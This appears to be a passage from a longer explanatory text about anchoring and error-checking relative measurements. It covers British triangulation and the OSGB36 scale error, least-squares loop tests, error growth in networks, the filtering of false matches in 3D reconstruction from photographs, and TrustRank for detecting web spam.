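The relations in a land survey come from geometry, which is certain, and measurements, which are always slightly wrong, whereas those in a table of film ratings depend on an assumption about taste. Until the 1950s most of the survey measurements were angles, because distances were much harder to measure accurately. A surveyor on a hilltop could measure the angle between two other hilltops with a theodolite, a telescope mounted on finely marked circles, but measuring a distance accurately took weeks of laying rods or tapes end to end across country.

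*Triangulation* covers a country with triangles whose corners are hilltops and towers. The angles of a triangle fix the ratios between its sides, which are proportional to the sines of the opposite angles. If the angles are 50°, 60° and 70° and the shortest side is 10 km, the others are 11.3 km and 12.3 km. Each of these is also a side of a neighbouring triangle, so one measured length gives all the others in the network.

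Without that length, the angles give only the network's shape. They would be the same if the network were twice the size, a hundred miles to the east or turned on its side. On a flat map, four more numbers are needed to fix the network: two for position, one for orientation and one for size. The coordinates of two stations determine all four, so two anchors are enough. But two anchors cannot reveal a mistake in their own coordinates, because any two different positions will fit the angles perfectly. If one is wrong, the whole network may come out at the wrong size and turned the wrong way, even though every angle is right.

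Errors in the angles are easier to catch. The angles of a flat triangle add up to 180°, and on the curved Earth to slightly more, by an amount surveyors can calculate. Two angles are therefore enough to work out the third, and measuring all three provides a check. The difference between the measured total and the correct one, called the *misclosure*, gives an idea of how good the measurements are.

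### Two surveys with one scale

Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, has triangulated Britain twice. The first survey, the Principal Triangulation, grew piecemeal between 1783 and 1853. According to Ordnance Survey's *The History of the Retriangulation of Great Britain* (1967), Captain Alexander Clarke then used 1,554 of its observed directions to fix 218 points. By 1935 surveyors could find too few of the old marks with certainty, and the local surveys behind the county maps disagreed by up to 50 feet along county boundaries.

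Observers began the second survey, the Retriangulation, in 1936, stopped when war began in 1939, and finished the main network in the early 1950s. A single calculation for the whole country would have been ideal, but the machines of 1936 couldn't do it, so Ordnance Survey divided the network into seven blocks and computed them by hand, fitting each later block to the edges of the earlier ones. The resulting coordinate system, OSGB36, underlies the National Grid on British maps.

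The first two blocks, which ran from the south coast to northern England, set the position, orientation and scale for the rest. Eleven of their stations stood exactly on stations of the old survey. The staff kept the new network's shape fixed and found the shift, turn and change of size that brought these stations closest to their old positions. They used *least squares*, which minimises the sum of the squared disagreements. Starting from one station, they wrote 20 equations for the latitudes and longitudes of the other ten, and solved them for four unknowns. The best fit left each station within a metre of its old position, so the eleven stations anchored the new network only on average.

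Accounts differ on where the old survey got its scale. Ordnance Survey's *National Grid and the OSGB36 TRF*, a current guide, traces it to a single distance measured on Hounslow Heath in 1784 with glass rods. Greaves (2004), in *OSTN02*, mentions two taped bases (lines whose lengths surveyors measure directly). The 1967 history supports Greaves on the number. The Hounslow Heath base came first, but Clarke took the scale from a weighted mean of two others, on Salisbury Plain and at Lough Foyle in the north of Ireland. "Taped" is wrong for Salisbury Plain at least, which surveyors measured with steel chains in 1794 and again with metal bars in 1849. The measured length of the Salisbury Plain base exceeded the length calculated from Lough Foyle by one part in 93,000, about 11 millimetres per kilometre.

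### What the new baselines showed

Ordnance Survey measured new bases in the 1930s. In late 1937 a team laid 24-metre metal tapes end to end along 11 km of the Ridgeway, an ancient track on the Berkshire Downs, passing them through holes cut in the walls of a barn at one point. In the summer of 1938 a team measured 7 km of shore at Lossiemouth in northern Scotland. Compared with these bases, the new network was too large by 7 parts per million (ppm), or 7 millimetres per kilometre, in the south and by 20 ppm in the north.

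The Ridgeway result was reliable, since a second measurement in 1951, with different tapes, differed by only 6.6 mm over the whole base. The Lossiemouth result was less reliable, because its short base had to be connected to the network's 30-mile sides through extra triangles, and surveys of those triangles in 1910–11 and 1937 differed by about 14 ppm.

Neither base set the scale, partly because both were measured too late. Local surveyors urgently needed coordinates, so the staff finished computing the first two blocks in April 1937, seven months before the Ridgeway measurement began. Ordnance Survey also wanted new large-scale plans to match the old ones as closely as possible. The planners knew that any scale error in the old survey would pass into the new one, but in 1935 they foresaw no practical use for more accurate lengths. Missile guidance and satellite tracking later required them.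 Major Martin Hotine, who directed the work, also preferred a dense network adjusted by geometry alone to one forced to agree with a few bases, and the trouble at Lossiemouth partly supports his caution.

In the 1950s surveyors became able to measure long distances quickly by timing radio waves, which allowed many more checks. The scale was too large by 7 to 10 ppm over most of southern and central England and Wales, 20 to 30 ppm in northern England, and 30 to 40 ppm in southern and central Scotland, before dropping to 15 ppm on the north coast. Ordnance Survey's history estimates the average error from south to north at 15 to 20 ppm. Greaves puts the total error at about 20 metres over the length of the country.

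The eleven-station fit had made this worse. The staff first took a provisional scale from one side of the old network, between Dunnose and Beacon Hill in southern England, and then enlarged everything by 15 ppm to suit all eleven stations. If they had kept the provisional scale, the average error would have been between zero and 5 ppm, but only by luck, since nobody had a reason to trust that side more than the others.

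The triangle misclosures did not reveal the scale error. An analysis of 919 misclosures found 469 positive and 450 negative, spread as random errors should be, and the average in most blocks was little more than one second of arc (1/3,600 of a degree). The uniform part of the scale error couldn't have shown up, because enlarging a triangle doesn't change its angles. The varying part came from small errors in the angles, which can add up across many triangles even when each triangle closes well.

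From the quality of the angles, Ordnance Survey calculated a probable error of 8 ppm for the change of scale between the Ridgeway and south-west Scotland, meaning that the change should exceed 8 ppm only half the time. The radio measurements gave a change of 34 ppm, of which errors in those measurements might explain about 5 ppm. Ordnance Survey suspected that the formula for the probable error didn't suit a network like this one, and that the narrow, contorted join between the second and third blocks might have distorted the third, but it did not settle the question.

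### A loop of three heights

Heights show the problem more simply than triangles do. Surveyors find them by levelling, which measures how far one point is above or below another. Suppose point A has a fixed height of 100.000 m. A team measures a rise of 10.02 m from A to B, a rise of 5.01 m from B to C, and a fall of 15.00 m from C back to A. These changes should add up to zero, but they add up to +0.03 m, which is called the misclosure of the loop.

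If a, b and c are the heights of the three points, least squares fixes a at 100 and chooses b and c to minimize

(b − a − 10.02)² + (c − b − 5.01)² + (a − c + 15.00)².

Each bracket is the *residual* of one leg, the correction to its measurement. The three corrections must add up to −0.03 m to close the loop, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. So each leg changes by −0.01 m, giving +10.01, +5.00 and −15.01. B is then at 110.01 m and C at 115.01 m. This assumes the legs are equally reliable. If the last one had twice the error variance (the square of its standard error) of each of the others, it would take half the total correction.

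Suppose A is really at 100 m but someone records it as 101 m. B becomes 111.01 m and C becomes 116.01 m. Adding a metre to a, b and c doesn't change the brackets, because each contains one height with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The residuals are still −0.01 m each, so the fit is as good as before even though all three heights are a metre too high. Similarly, enlarging a triangulation network by 20 ppm changes every distance but leaves the angles the same.

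### Testing measurements and fixed points

Least squares can also disguise a blunder in the measurements. If someone misread one leg by 3 cm, the method would still correct all three by a centimetre, and nobody could tell from the residuals which leg was wrong.

The geodesist Willem Baarda devised a test for finding the bad measurement in a network with more redundancy. The test divides each residual by the standard deviation it would have if the network contained only random errors. If those errors are normally distributed, a result beyond 3.29 in either direction has a one in a thousand chance of occurring without a blunder, so surveyors would treat the measurement as suspect.

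Suppose we add a fourth point, D, with legs to A and C. The leg between A and C now belongs to two loops. Every leg has a standard error of 1 cm, but the A–C measurement is wrong by 6 cm and the other four happen to be exact. Least squares gives A–C a residual of 3 cm and each of the others 1.5 cm, ignoring signs. With ordinary errors, the standard deviations of these residuals would be 0.71 cm and 0.61 cm. Dividing each residual by its standard deviation gives test values of 4.2 for A–C and 2.4 for the rest, so only the faulty leg crosses the threshold.

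The test does not always show which measurement is wrong. A–B and B–C lie in exactly the same loops, so their test values are always the same size, and a blunder in one looks like a blunder in the other. Two blunders at once may also make a good measurement look bad.

The height of A has no residual, because it is fixed and all the other heights adjust to it. As with the 1,000 statements, only a second anchor can test it. Suppose surveyors also fix C, correctly, at 115.01 m, while A is still wrongly recorded as 101 m. The two fixed heights differ by 14.01 m, but the measured legs give a difference of 15.00 m by the direct route and 15.03 m through B. The surveyors can now see that there is an error of about a metre, but not whether it is in A or C.

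In triangulation, two stations are just enough to place the network, so testing them requires a third station or a measured base. The eleven stations tested whether the old and new surveys agreed on the shape of England, but they couldn't test the scale, which all eleven had taken from Clarke. The Ridgeway base could test the scale because its length came from tapes checked at the National Physical Laboratory and was independent of the old survey.

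Comparing the old and new surveys directly had a similar limit, because either could have been wrong. At the northern tip of Shetland, their positions for the same places differed by up to 18 metres. In 1953 surveyors used pulses of light to measure one side of the new network there and found its scale only about 6 ppm too large. With this third measurement and a check on direction, Ordnance Survey could attribute most of the difference to the old survey.

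### Uncertainty and distance from the anchor

Even without blunders, positions usually become less certain farther from an anchor. When surveyors level along a line, the variances of the legs add up, so the standard error grows with the square root of the number of legs. If each leg has a standard error of 1 cm, the height after 100 legs has a standard error of 10 cm.

Extra routes back to the anchor slow this growth. Barooah and Hespanha (2009), in *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, calculated the size of this effect in networks where one point is fixed and people measure the differences between neighbouring points, with independent errors that average zero.

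Their proof treats the network as an electrical circuit in which each measurement is a resistor whose resistance equals the measurement's variance. The variance of the best estimate for any point equals the *effective resistance* between that point and the anchor, which is the resistance a meter connected to the two would show. Resistances in a row add up, just as variances do along a line. When there are several routes, the current divides among them and the effective resistance falls.

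In a flat grid, the variance grows only with the logarithm of the distance. In a three-dimensional lattice it stays below a fixed limit, however far away the point is. For very large regular networks whose legs each have a standard error of 1 cm, the known formulas for resistor grids give these standard errors, in centimetres:

| Legs from the anchor | Line | Flat square grid | Cubic lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
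| 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.71 |

So one anchor may be enough for a huge lattice, while a long line needs new anchors at intervals. The number of measurements at each point is a poor guide to which case applies. Barooah and Hespanha compare three networks in which every point has six neighbours: a line where each point connects to the nearest three on either side, a flat grid of triangles, and a cubic lattice. As distance from the anchor increases, the variance grows proportionally in the line and logarithmically in the grid, but stays below a fixed limit in the lattice. Extra links between nearby points reduce the error by a constant factor but don't change how it grows with distance.

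Errors in Britain's triangulation grew much faster than the table suggests, although the network looks like a flat grid. Barooah and Hespanha assume that each measurement gives a complete difference in position, in known units and relative to a common north. Angles don't give this, so a triangulation network also has to carry its scale and direction from triangle to triangle. An error in scale causes an error in position proportional to distance. A scale error of 20 ppm is 2 cm over a kilometre and 20 metres over a thousand kilometres.

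### Changing which positions are true by definition

Coordinates become harder to correct once other work depends on them. In 1943 Ordnance Survey needed positions for a new survey of London, so it split the unfinished block covering south-east England and East Anglia in two and smoothed out the disagreements along the join. A single calculation for the whole block, completed in 1951, gave more probable positions, which differed from the published ones by up to 1.85 metres. Ordnance Survey kept the published positions because local surveys based on them had proved satisfactory.

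Satellite positioning raised the same problem for the whole country. By 2000 Ordnance Survey was running a network of satellite receivers that gave users access to ETRS89, a European coordinate system accurate to about a centimetre. Many countries were redrawing their maps to match, but Ordnance Survey kept the National Grid, including its distortions, and provided a *transformation* that converts satellite positions into grid coordinates.

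Greaves describes how Ordnance Survey built the 2002 version, OSTN02. The team used 3,279 existing control points whose positions surveyors had measured with satellite receivers, helped by helicopters in the Highlands and on the remotest islands. For another 1,010 points, the team calculated satellite-system positions from the old triangulation measurements. At each point, the difference between the two sets of coordinates gave the local shift. The team joined the points into triangles, estimated the shifts in between, and stored the results in a table with an entry for every square kilometre. The table therefore reproduces the uneven scale left by the seven blocks, which a single formula for the whole country couldn't do accurately enough.

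The team then tested the transformation on 145 points that it had not used to build the table. The typical difference between the converted and archived coordinates was 9.9 cm, just within the 10 cm target, and the largest was 23.8 cm. These tests measured how well OSTN02 reproduced the old grid, not whether that grid had the right scale.

A difference like this used to count as an error in the transformation, because the archived coordinates of the triangulation stations defined the National Grid. In 2002 Ordnance Survey made satellite positions plus OSTN02 the definition instead, and the archived coordinates, Greaves writes, "will no longer be true, by definition". If the two now differ by 20 cm at a hilltop pillar, the archived coordinates are wrong, even though neither the pillar nor the map has moved.

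The National Grid is still about 20 metres too long, even after the reversal. A satellite position is almost free of the old scale error, but the conversion puts the error back so that the result matches the map. According to Ordnance Survey's guide, an updated transformation, OSTN15, took over in August 2016 and now defines the grid together with the satellite receivers.

The United States has chosen to replace its coordinates. The National Geodetic Survey, part of the federal agency NOAA, is preparing to retire NAD 83, its present system for horizontal positions, and adopt four new reference frames, each tied to a tectonic plate. The North American frame is NATRF2022. A new height system will come with the frames. GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames* gives an expected change of 0.8 to 1.3 feet for heights in South Carolina.

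The plates move, and anchors on the ground move with them. A satellite receiver in Columbia, South Carolina, shifts by about 14 mm a year in the global system, or about 10 cm between 2020 and 2027. The new frame will rotate with the North American plate, so that station's horizontal coordinates will change by only 1.2 cm over the same seven years. On the coast of Washington State, near the edge of the plate, more of the movement will remain in the coordinates.

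The switch to the new frames has not happened yet. The National Geodetic Survey's *Public Testing Period Ends on Specific NSRS Modernization Products* (2026) declared them stable enough for organisations to plan around. Public testing of the main software tools began on 15 September 2026, and NOAA's *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System* warns against using the test versions for operational work. The agency will stop accepting new data under the current system on 13 January 2027, and GPS World expects the official change in the first quarter of that year.

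## Three-dimensional models from photographs: how errors add up and how loops expose them

Software that builds a three-dimensional model from tourist photographs first has to work out which of them show the same part of the building, whereas a surveyor already knows which hilltop the theodolite is pointing at. The relations the software infers between photographs can therefore be wrong in two ways. A measurement may be slightly off, as a surveyor's angle may be, or the software may have matched photographs of different walls, in which case the relation between them is false.

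The technique is called structure from motion, and *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) describes its usual steps. The software finds distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corner of a window, and matches them with points in other photographs. From the matches between two photographs, it calculates how far the camera turned between them and in which direction it moved. It can't calculate how far the camera moved, because a small model seen from close up looks the same as a large building seen from farther away. The software then looks for the camera orientations that best fit all the measured rotations, and then for the camera positions. A final adjustment refines everything together, much as least squares does in a land survey. Some programs, including the widely used COLMAP, instead add photographs one at a time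 and readjust as they go.

As in triangulation, the measurements determine only the model's shape. Its location, orientation and size require seven more numbers. Three known camera positions are enough, unless the cameras stood in a straight line. These positions give nine numbers for seven unknowns, so an error in one usually makes the triangle they form differ in shape from the corresponding triangle in the model. If only the orientations are needed, one known camera orientation is enough, but an error in it rotates the whole model without creating any inconsistency.

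### A hundred links in a row

If 100 links join a row of photographs, and each link is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, then the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

Small measurement errors also add up. If they are random, their total grows with the square root of the number of links, as in levelling, so an error of about 0.1° in each measured turn typically becomes about 1° after 100 links. If every turn is measured 0.1° too large, the errors don't cancel and the total is 10°.

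The figure of 0.37 depends on the links failing independently. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied what we can conclude without that assumption. He defined the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false, and his best-known theorem is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966. The bound holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum.

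With three premises that are each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 97% certain. With 100 such premises, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that this worst case is possible whenever the conclusion depends on every premise. For example, if exactly one of 100 links is wrong each time, chosen at random, each link is 99% reliable but the chain is never entirely right.

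The theorem limits how often the conclusion is false, but the conclusion can still be true when a premise is false. In the example of the 1,000 statements, the value after a chain of 100 "same" or "opposite" relations was right 57% of the time, although all 100 relations were right only 37% of the time. The other 20 percentage points are cases where an even number of errors cancelled out. With photographs, an error of 5° to the left followed by one of 5° to the right leaves the last camera pointing the right way, although the cameras in between are all off.

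Conclusions that don't depend on every premise are much safer. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, so if each answer is 99% certain, the theorem again guarantees nothing. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are false. A refined version of the theorem therefore divides each answer's uncertainty by 30, which gives a total of at most 21%. If the errors are also independent, the uncertainty is less than one in ten billion. Nearly all our confidence in such a survey comes from independence, which Adams and Levine regard as an inductive assumption, not a matter of logic.

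### Checking loops

A photograph of a popular building usually matches many others, so the links between matched photographs form loops. Connecting n photographs takes at least n − 1 links, and, as with the 1,000 statements, each additional link adds one independent loop. A connected network with m links therefore has m − n + 1 independent loops. With 1,000 photographs and 10,000 matched pairs, that is 9,001.

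The software checks a loop by combining its rotations, which should cancel out. If the cameras are level, it can add the angles. Suppose the camera turns 30° from photograph A to photograph B and 40° from B to C. The turn from C back to A should be −70°. If the software measures −72°, the total is −2° instead of 0°, which could be ordinary measurement error.

A false match can cause a much larger misclosure. For example, a photographer might go from the front of a building to the back in three turns of 60°. If the back looks like the front, the software may mistake them for the same wall, match the last photograph directly with the first, and measure a turn of about 0° between them. The three turns add up to 180°, so the loop fails to close by about 180°.

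When cameras also tilt, each rotation is a 3×3 matrix. The software multiplies the matrices in order, because turning and then tilting gives a different result from tilting and then turning. If the loop closes perfectly, the product is the identity matrix, which means no rotation. Otherwise, the product is a rotation about some axis, and the angle of that rotation is the misclosure.

Because a failed loop doesn't show which of its links is wrong, Christopher Zach, Manfred Klopschitz and Marc Pollefeys proposed a method in 2010 that infers the bad links from many loops at once. It treats each link as either right or wrong and uses Bayes' rule to find which links are probably wrong, given the misclosures of all the loops.

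A simplified calculation shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose each link has a 10% chance of being false before any test, and a loop closes only if all its links are right. If one triangle fails to close, the chance that each of its links is false rises to 37%. If a second triangle that shares one link with the first also fails, the chance is 75% for the shared link and 20% for each of the other four. If a third triangle containing the shared link fails too, the chance that this link is false rises to 94%. If the first triangle fails but the second closes, the shared link must be right, and each of the other two links in the first triangle has a 53% chance of being false.

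Short loops are more informative than long ones. With the same 10% error rate, a loop of 20 links has an 88% chance of containing at least one false link, so its failure raises the probability that a given link is false only from 10% to 11%. Measurement errors also make long loops harder to judge. If each rotation has a random error of 1°, a triangle typically fails to close by 1.7° and a loop of 100 links by 10°. A blunder of 8° would stand out in the triangle but not in the long loop.

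### Finding orientations when most relations are false

The software can also look for the orientations that best fit all the relations, without first deciding which relations to trust. In *Angular Synchronization by Eigenvectors and Semidefinite Programming*, Singer (2009) showed how to do this for angles, using a method closely related to the one Cucuringu applied to votes in Congress.

We can picture each camera's unknown orientation as an arrow on a dial. Turning a neighbour's arrow by the measured angle between the two cameras gives one estimate of this camera's arrow. For each camera, the method adds up the estimates from all its neighbours, and it repeats this until the directions settle. The resulting arrows form the leading eigenvector of the table of measurements, which is the set of arrows that multiplying by the table lengthens by the largest common factor without turning any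 of them.

This works because true measurements agree and random errors mostly cancel. Suppose a camera has 1,000 neighbours whose arrows are already right, but only 10% of the measurements are good. The 100 good estimates add up to an arrow 100 units long, while the 900 bad ones point in random directions and add up to only about 30 units. If only 2% of the measurements were good, the bad estimates would outweigh the good ones, at about 31 units to 20.

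In general, the good estimates add up to n times the share p of good measurements, and the bad ones to roughly √n, so the method needs np² to be large. *Sync-Rank* (2015) gives this condition for networks in which every pair has a measurement. For sparser networks with m measured pairs, Singer proved that no method can recover the angles accurately if the share of good measurements is far below √(n/m). For 1,000 photographs, √(n/m) is about 32% with 10,000 measured pairs and 4.5% with all 499,500. The required share falls as more pairs are measured, but these figures are not exact thresholds.

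Singer's condition concerns random errors. Lerman and Shi (2019), in *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing*, allow an adversary to choose which relations to falsify and how. Their method first scores each relation by the average misclosure of the loops through it. It then repeatedly recalculates the scores, giving less weight to loops whose other relations scored badly. The score of a good relation that shares loops with bad ones gradually improves.

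Lerman and Shi proved that, if the uncorrupted measurements are exact, the method recovers every orientation as long as the share of corrupted loops through each relation stays below a fixed limit. If 10% of relations are false at random, 19% of the triangles through a given relation have a false relation among their other two. But an adversary who concentrates the false relations around a few photographs can violate the condition there, even if very few relations are false overall. If the uncorrupted measurements have small errors, the recovered orientations are slightly off.

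Positions are harder to check, because a pair of photographs gives the direction from one camera to the other but not the distance. *Cycle-Sync* (2025) describes an earlier method that looks for bad directions in loops of three cameras. It requires the three directions to lie in a plane, since every triangle is flat. This is a weaker test than the one for rotations, because a wrong direction that lies in the plane passes. If all the photographers stood on level ground and held their cameras at the same height, every direction would be horizontal, and the plane test alone couldn't reject any of them.

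### Errors that close the loop

Two false matches in a loop cancel if each is off by 180°, just as two wrong relations cancel in a loop of true-or-false statements.

An error that all the links share can cancel as well. Suppose a photographer stands still and turns the camera, and the software uses the wrong focal length, so it measures every turn as 1% too large. Turns of 30°, 40° and −70° become 30.3°, 40.4° and −70.7°, which still add up to zero. The error shows only in a loop that goes full circle, where 360° comes out as 363.6°. Short loops are better for locating a single false link, but some shared errors can be detected only with a long loop.

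The hardest errors to catch are false matches that agree with one another, and buildings with similar sides produce many of them. Suppose 100 photographs show the front of a symmetrical building and 100 show the back, and the software matches every front photograph with every back one as though they showed the same wall. The resulting 10,000 false relations all fit a folded model, which places the photographers from the back at the front. The true relations among the front photographs and among the back photographs also fit this model, so every loop in the set closes.

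Photographs of the sides could reveal the mistake. Suppose there are ten, and each correctly matches 20 photographs of the front and 20 of the back. A loop that goes from front to back through one of them and returns by a false match ends 180° from its starting orientation. But the folded model can satisfy 200 of the side photographs' 400 relations and break only the other 200, while the true model breaks all 10,000 false front-to-back relations. A method that seeks the best overall fit will therefore choose the folded model.

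The guarantees don't apply here. The false measurements all support the same wrong answer, so they aren't random in the way Singer's model requires. They also break Lerman and Shi's condition, since nearly every triangle through a false front-to-back link contains a second false link, and the two errors cancel. If nobody photographed the sides, no loop fails the consistency check.

### Buildings with matching façades

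In *Doppelgangers*, Cai, Tung and colleagues (2023) call this the Big Ben problem, after the London clock tower whose four sides look almost the same. Without special treatment, COLMAP collapsed the Arc de Triomphe and the Brandenburg Gate onto one side, and added extra towers and domes to several cathedrals. These errors occur even when matches are strong. COLMAP normally accepts a pair of photographs with at least 15 matching points, but when Cai and colleagues raised the minimum to 150, it still reconstructed only five of 16 difficult scenes correctly.

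Older methods look for signs of error across the whole collection, such as failed loops. *Distinguishing the Indistinguishable* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), for example, uses the way the photographs connect to one another, because some façades look too similar to tell apart by appearance. Cai and colleagues instead trained a classifier to judge each pair of photographs separately. Opposite sides of a building usually differ somewhere, perhaps in a sculpture or the background, even if most of their details match.

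For training, they needed pairs of photographs already labeled as showing the same wall or different ones. They found them on Wikimedia Commons, where volunteers sort photographs into categories such as the north and south façades of a church. This gave about 76,000 photographs of 222 landmarks and more than a million similar-looking pairs, of which 178,000 showed different surfaces. To make more pairs of different surfaces, they took two photographs of the same wall and flipped one left to right, so that it showed a different, mirror-image building.

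The classifier receives the two photographs, roughly aligned, along with maps of their distinctive points and of the points that match. A cluster of distinctive points with no matches suggests that something is different there. Without these maps, average precision, a score for how well the classifier ranks true pairs above false ones, fell from 93.6% to 64.7%. The full version, trained on more data, reached 95.2% on buildings absent from its training data, compared with 83.4% for counting matched points with a standard method.

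Cai and colleagues then used the classifier to remove suspect links before running COLMAP. COLMAP alone got none of the 16 scenes right. With the filter, and the same cut-off score for every scene, it got 12 right, split one into too many pieces, and still got three wrong. The best older method they tested got ten right, and the method of Yan and colleagues got seven. Working from pairs alone was therefore surprisingly effective, although the classifier could also be combined with loop tests.

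### Checking models against known locations

The first classifier did worse away from famous landmarks. *Doppelgangers++* (Xiangli, Cai and colleagues, 2024) collected 258,000 photographs of ordinary streets and buildings at 149 sites in 15 countries, each with a rough GPS position and compass direction. If two photographs have many matching points but were taken far apart, the photographs probably show different things. The team used rules like this to label 53,000 pairs. The new classifier also uses the internal calculations of MASt3R, a model that estimates three-dimensional shape from two photographs.

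They trained both classifiers on the same data and tested them on street photographs from a separate collection. The cut-off was strict, allowing no more than 1% of the accepted matches to be false. The new classifier kept 74% of the true matches, and the old one kept almost none. The strict cut-off matters because a few false matches can ruin a model.

A folded model can be perfectly consistent, so Xiangli and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether a finished model was right. They took street photographs with recorded locations from the website Mapillary and used COLMAP to find each one's position in the model. They then looked for a single shift, rotation and change of size that would bring as many of these positions as possible close to the recorded locations. A folded model puts cameras from opposite sides of the building on the same side, so no such alignment can fit them all.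 The table gives the share of photographs that fitted.

| Building | COLMAP alone | With Doppelgangers | With Doppelgangers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc de Triomphe | 70% | 97% | 99% |
| Big Ben | 56% | 83% | 83% |
| Brandenburg Gate | 44% | 90% | 91% |
| Belvedere, Vienna | 52% | 45% | 87% |

The team used the recorded locations as anchors only for testing, because it wanted a method that works when photographs have no reliable location. The locations contain errors, so the figures are better for comparing methods on one building than for comparing results across buildings.

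A correct model may come in separate pieces, each of which needs its own anchors. COLMAP alone joined 2,137 photographs of the Brandenburg Gate into one model. With Doppelgangers++ removing false links, it produced two models, one from 1,398 photographs and the other from 603. There may be too few photographs of the sides to connect the front to the back without those links.

### Removing too many links

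A filter can do more harm by removing true links than the false links it catches would have done. In *XDG*, Chen, Southall and colleagues (2026) tested this on 34 sets of photographs taken from very different angles and heights, with camera positions known to within centimetres. They scored each model out of 100 for how closely it reproduced the relative positions and orientations of pairs of cameras, with no credit for errors above 10°.

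Filtering by Doppelgangers++ raised the average score from 29 to 45 with GLUEMAP, a newer program that Pan and colleagues developed, but lowered it from 31 to 26 with COLMAP. XDG, the team's own classifier, gave almost the same results. Chen and colleagues suggest that COLMAP had found too few matches to begin with, so removing some left too little to build on. GLUEMAP guards against this by first accepting only pairs that Doppelgangers++ scores above 0.8, then lowering the cut-off in steps of 0.1 if these don't connect all the photographs. This keeps the model together, but the links added last are the most likely to be false, and they may be the only ones joining two parts of the building.

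XDG's main advantage is speed. It takes about 34 milliseconds per pair, compared with 118 for Doppelgangers++, and is almost as accurate on the original landmark test. On three large sets totaling about 23,000 photographs, it cut the filtering time from 50 hours to 15. It did clearly worse on one set, an indoor scene, where the score fell from 28 to 20.

Judging pairs separately also ignores what other photographs could reveal. *MVDG* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with VGGT, a model that reconstructs a scene from many photographs at once. VGGT correctly reconstructed a place with repeated patterns from eight photographs, including some that showed how its parts connected, but when given only two photographs from different viewpoints, it merged them into one false scene. MVDG therefore builds its classifier on VGGT and processes many photographs together. The classifier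 was right on 94.4% of pairs in the test set of everyday scenes, compared with 93.6% for Doppelgangers++, but on only 88.9% of the landmark pairs, compared with 93.7%.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that faulty labels explain part of that gap. The landmark labels come from broad categories such as "north" and "south", and no exact rule sets how far apart two views must be to count as different. In one example, two pairs had opposite labels even though the viewpoints in each pair differed by about 45°. These labels are the classifier's verified facts, and a wrong one can distort both its training and the test meant to reveal its mistakes.

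Other researchers have started to correct the labels or do without them. *FlexGlue* (2026) cleaned the 3,180 test pairs of everyday scenes by hand and built a new test of 3,000 indoor and outdoor pairs. It also trained one version of its classifier without labelled look-alikes, using only mirrored photographs and pairs that don't overlap, so nobody had to judge whether two similar walls were the same.

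## Web search and file sharing: spreading trust from known good sources

False matches between photographs are accidental, but people create false relations on the web deliberately, because a high place in search results brings visitors and money. Pages built to mislead search engines are called web spam. One common kind is a large group of bogus pages that all link to a single target.

Search engines can spread trust from known good pages because they treat links as evidence. PageRank, the best-known method, gives every page a small fixed score and lets each page pass most of its score along its links, so a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. PageRank uses only the links between pages and doesn't start from any pages that someone has checked.

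In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) added anchors called *seeds*, a small set of pages that a person has inspected and found to be good. Their method, TrustRank, relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones, since someone making a useful page has little reason to. A link from a good page is therefore evidence in favour of the page it leads to. Linking to a good page isn't evidence that a page is itself good, because spam pages often do this too.

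### Trust that splits and fades

TrustRank doesn't treat every page reachable from a seed as good. Each extra link adds a chance of reaching a bad page, much as errors grow with distance from a fixed point in a survey. Each page therefore divides its trust equally among the pages it links to, on the theory that people choose links less carefully when a page has hundreds of them. Some trust also disappears at every step, and the seeds receive a fresh supply. In symbols,

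t = aTt + (1 − a)d.

Here t lists the trust scores of all pages, T divides each page's score among the pages it links to, and d divides one unit equally among the seeds. The constant a, usually 0.85, is the share of trust that passes along links in each round. The program puts an estimate of t into the right-hand side, gets a new estimate, and repeats until the scores barely change.

Suppose a university page is the only seed, and it links to a library and a forum. The library links to the forum, and the forum links back to the university. A spam page also links to the university, but no page links to it.

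| Round | University | Library | Forum | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 0.064 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0 |
| Final | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.356 | 0 |

The spam page gets no trust, however many good pages it links to. But if a spammer posts a link to it in a comment on the forum, the forum's trust splits two ways, and the spam page ends up with 0.131, not far below the library's new score of 0.167.

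### 178 seeds for 31 million sites

The most useful seeds are good pages whose links lead to many other pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for candidates using what they called inverse PageRank, which is PageRank calculated with every link reversed. A page scores highly if it links to many pages that themselves link to many pages.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" reports a test on everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, several billion pages grouped into 31,003,946 sites. The sites with the highest inverse PageRank included a lot of spam, because some spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. The team took the top 25,000 sites and discarded those that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. One member of the team inspected the first 1,250 of these, looking for sites that were free of spam and run by an identifiable body, such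 as a university, a government agency or a company. He or she kept 178 as seeds, about one for every 174,000 sites in the index.

To compare TrustRank with PageRank, the team listed the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score. The first group had 86 sites, and the last had 5 million. The same person then inspected 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, with 613 good and 135 spam.

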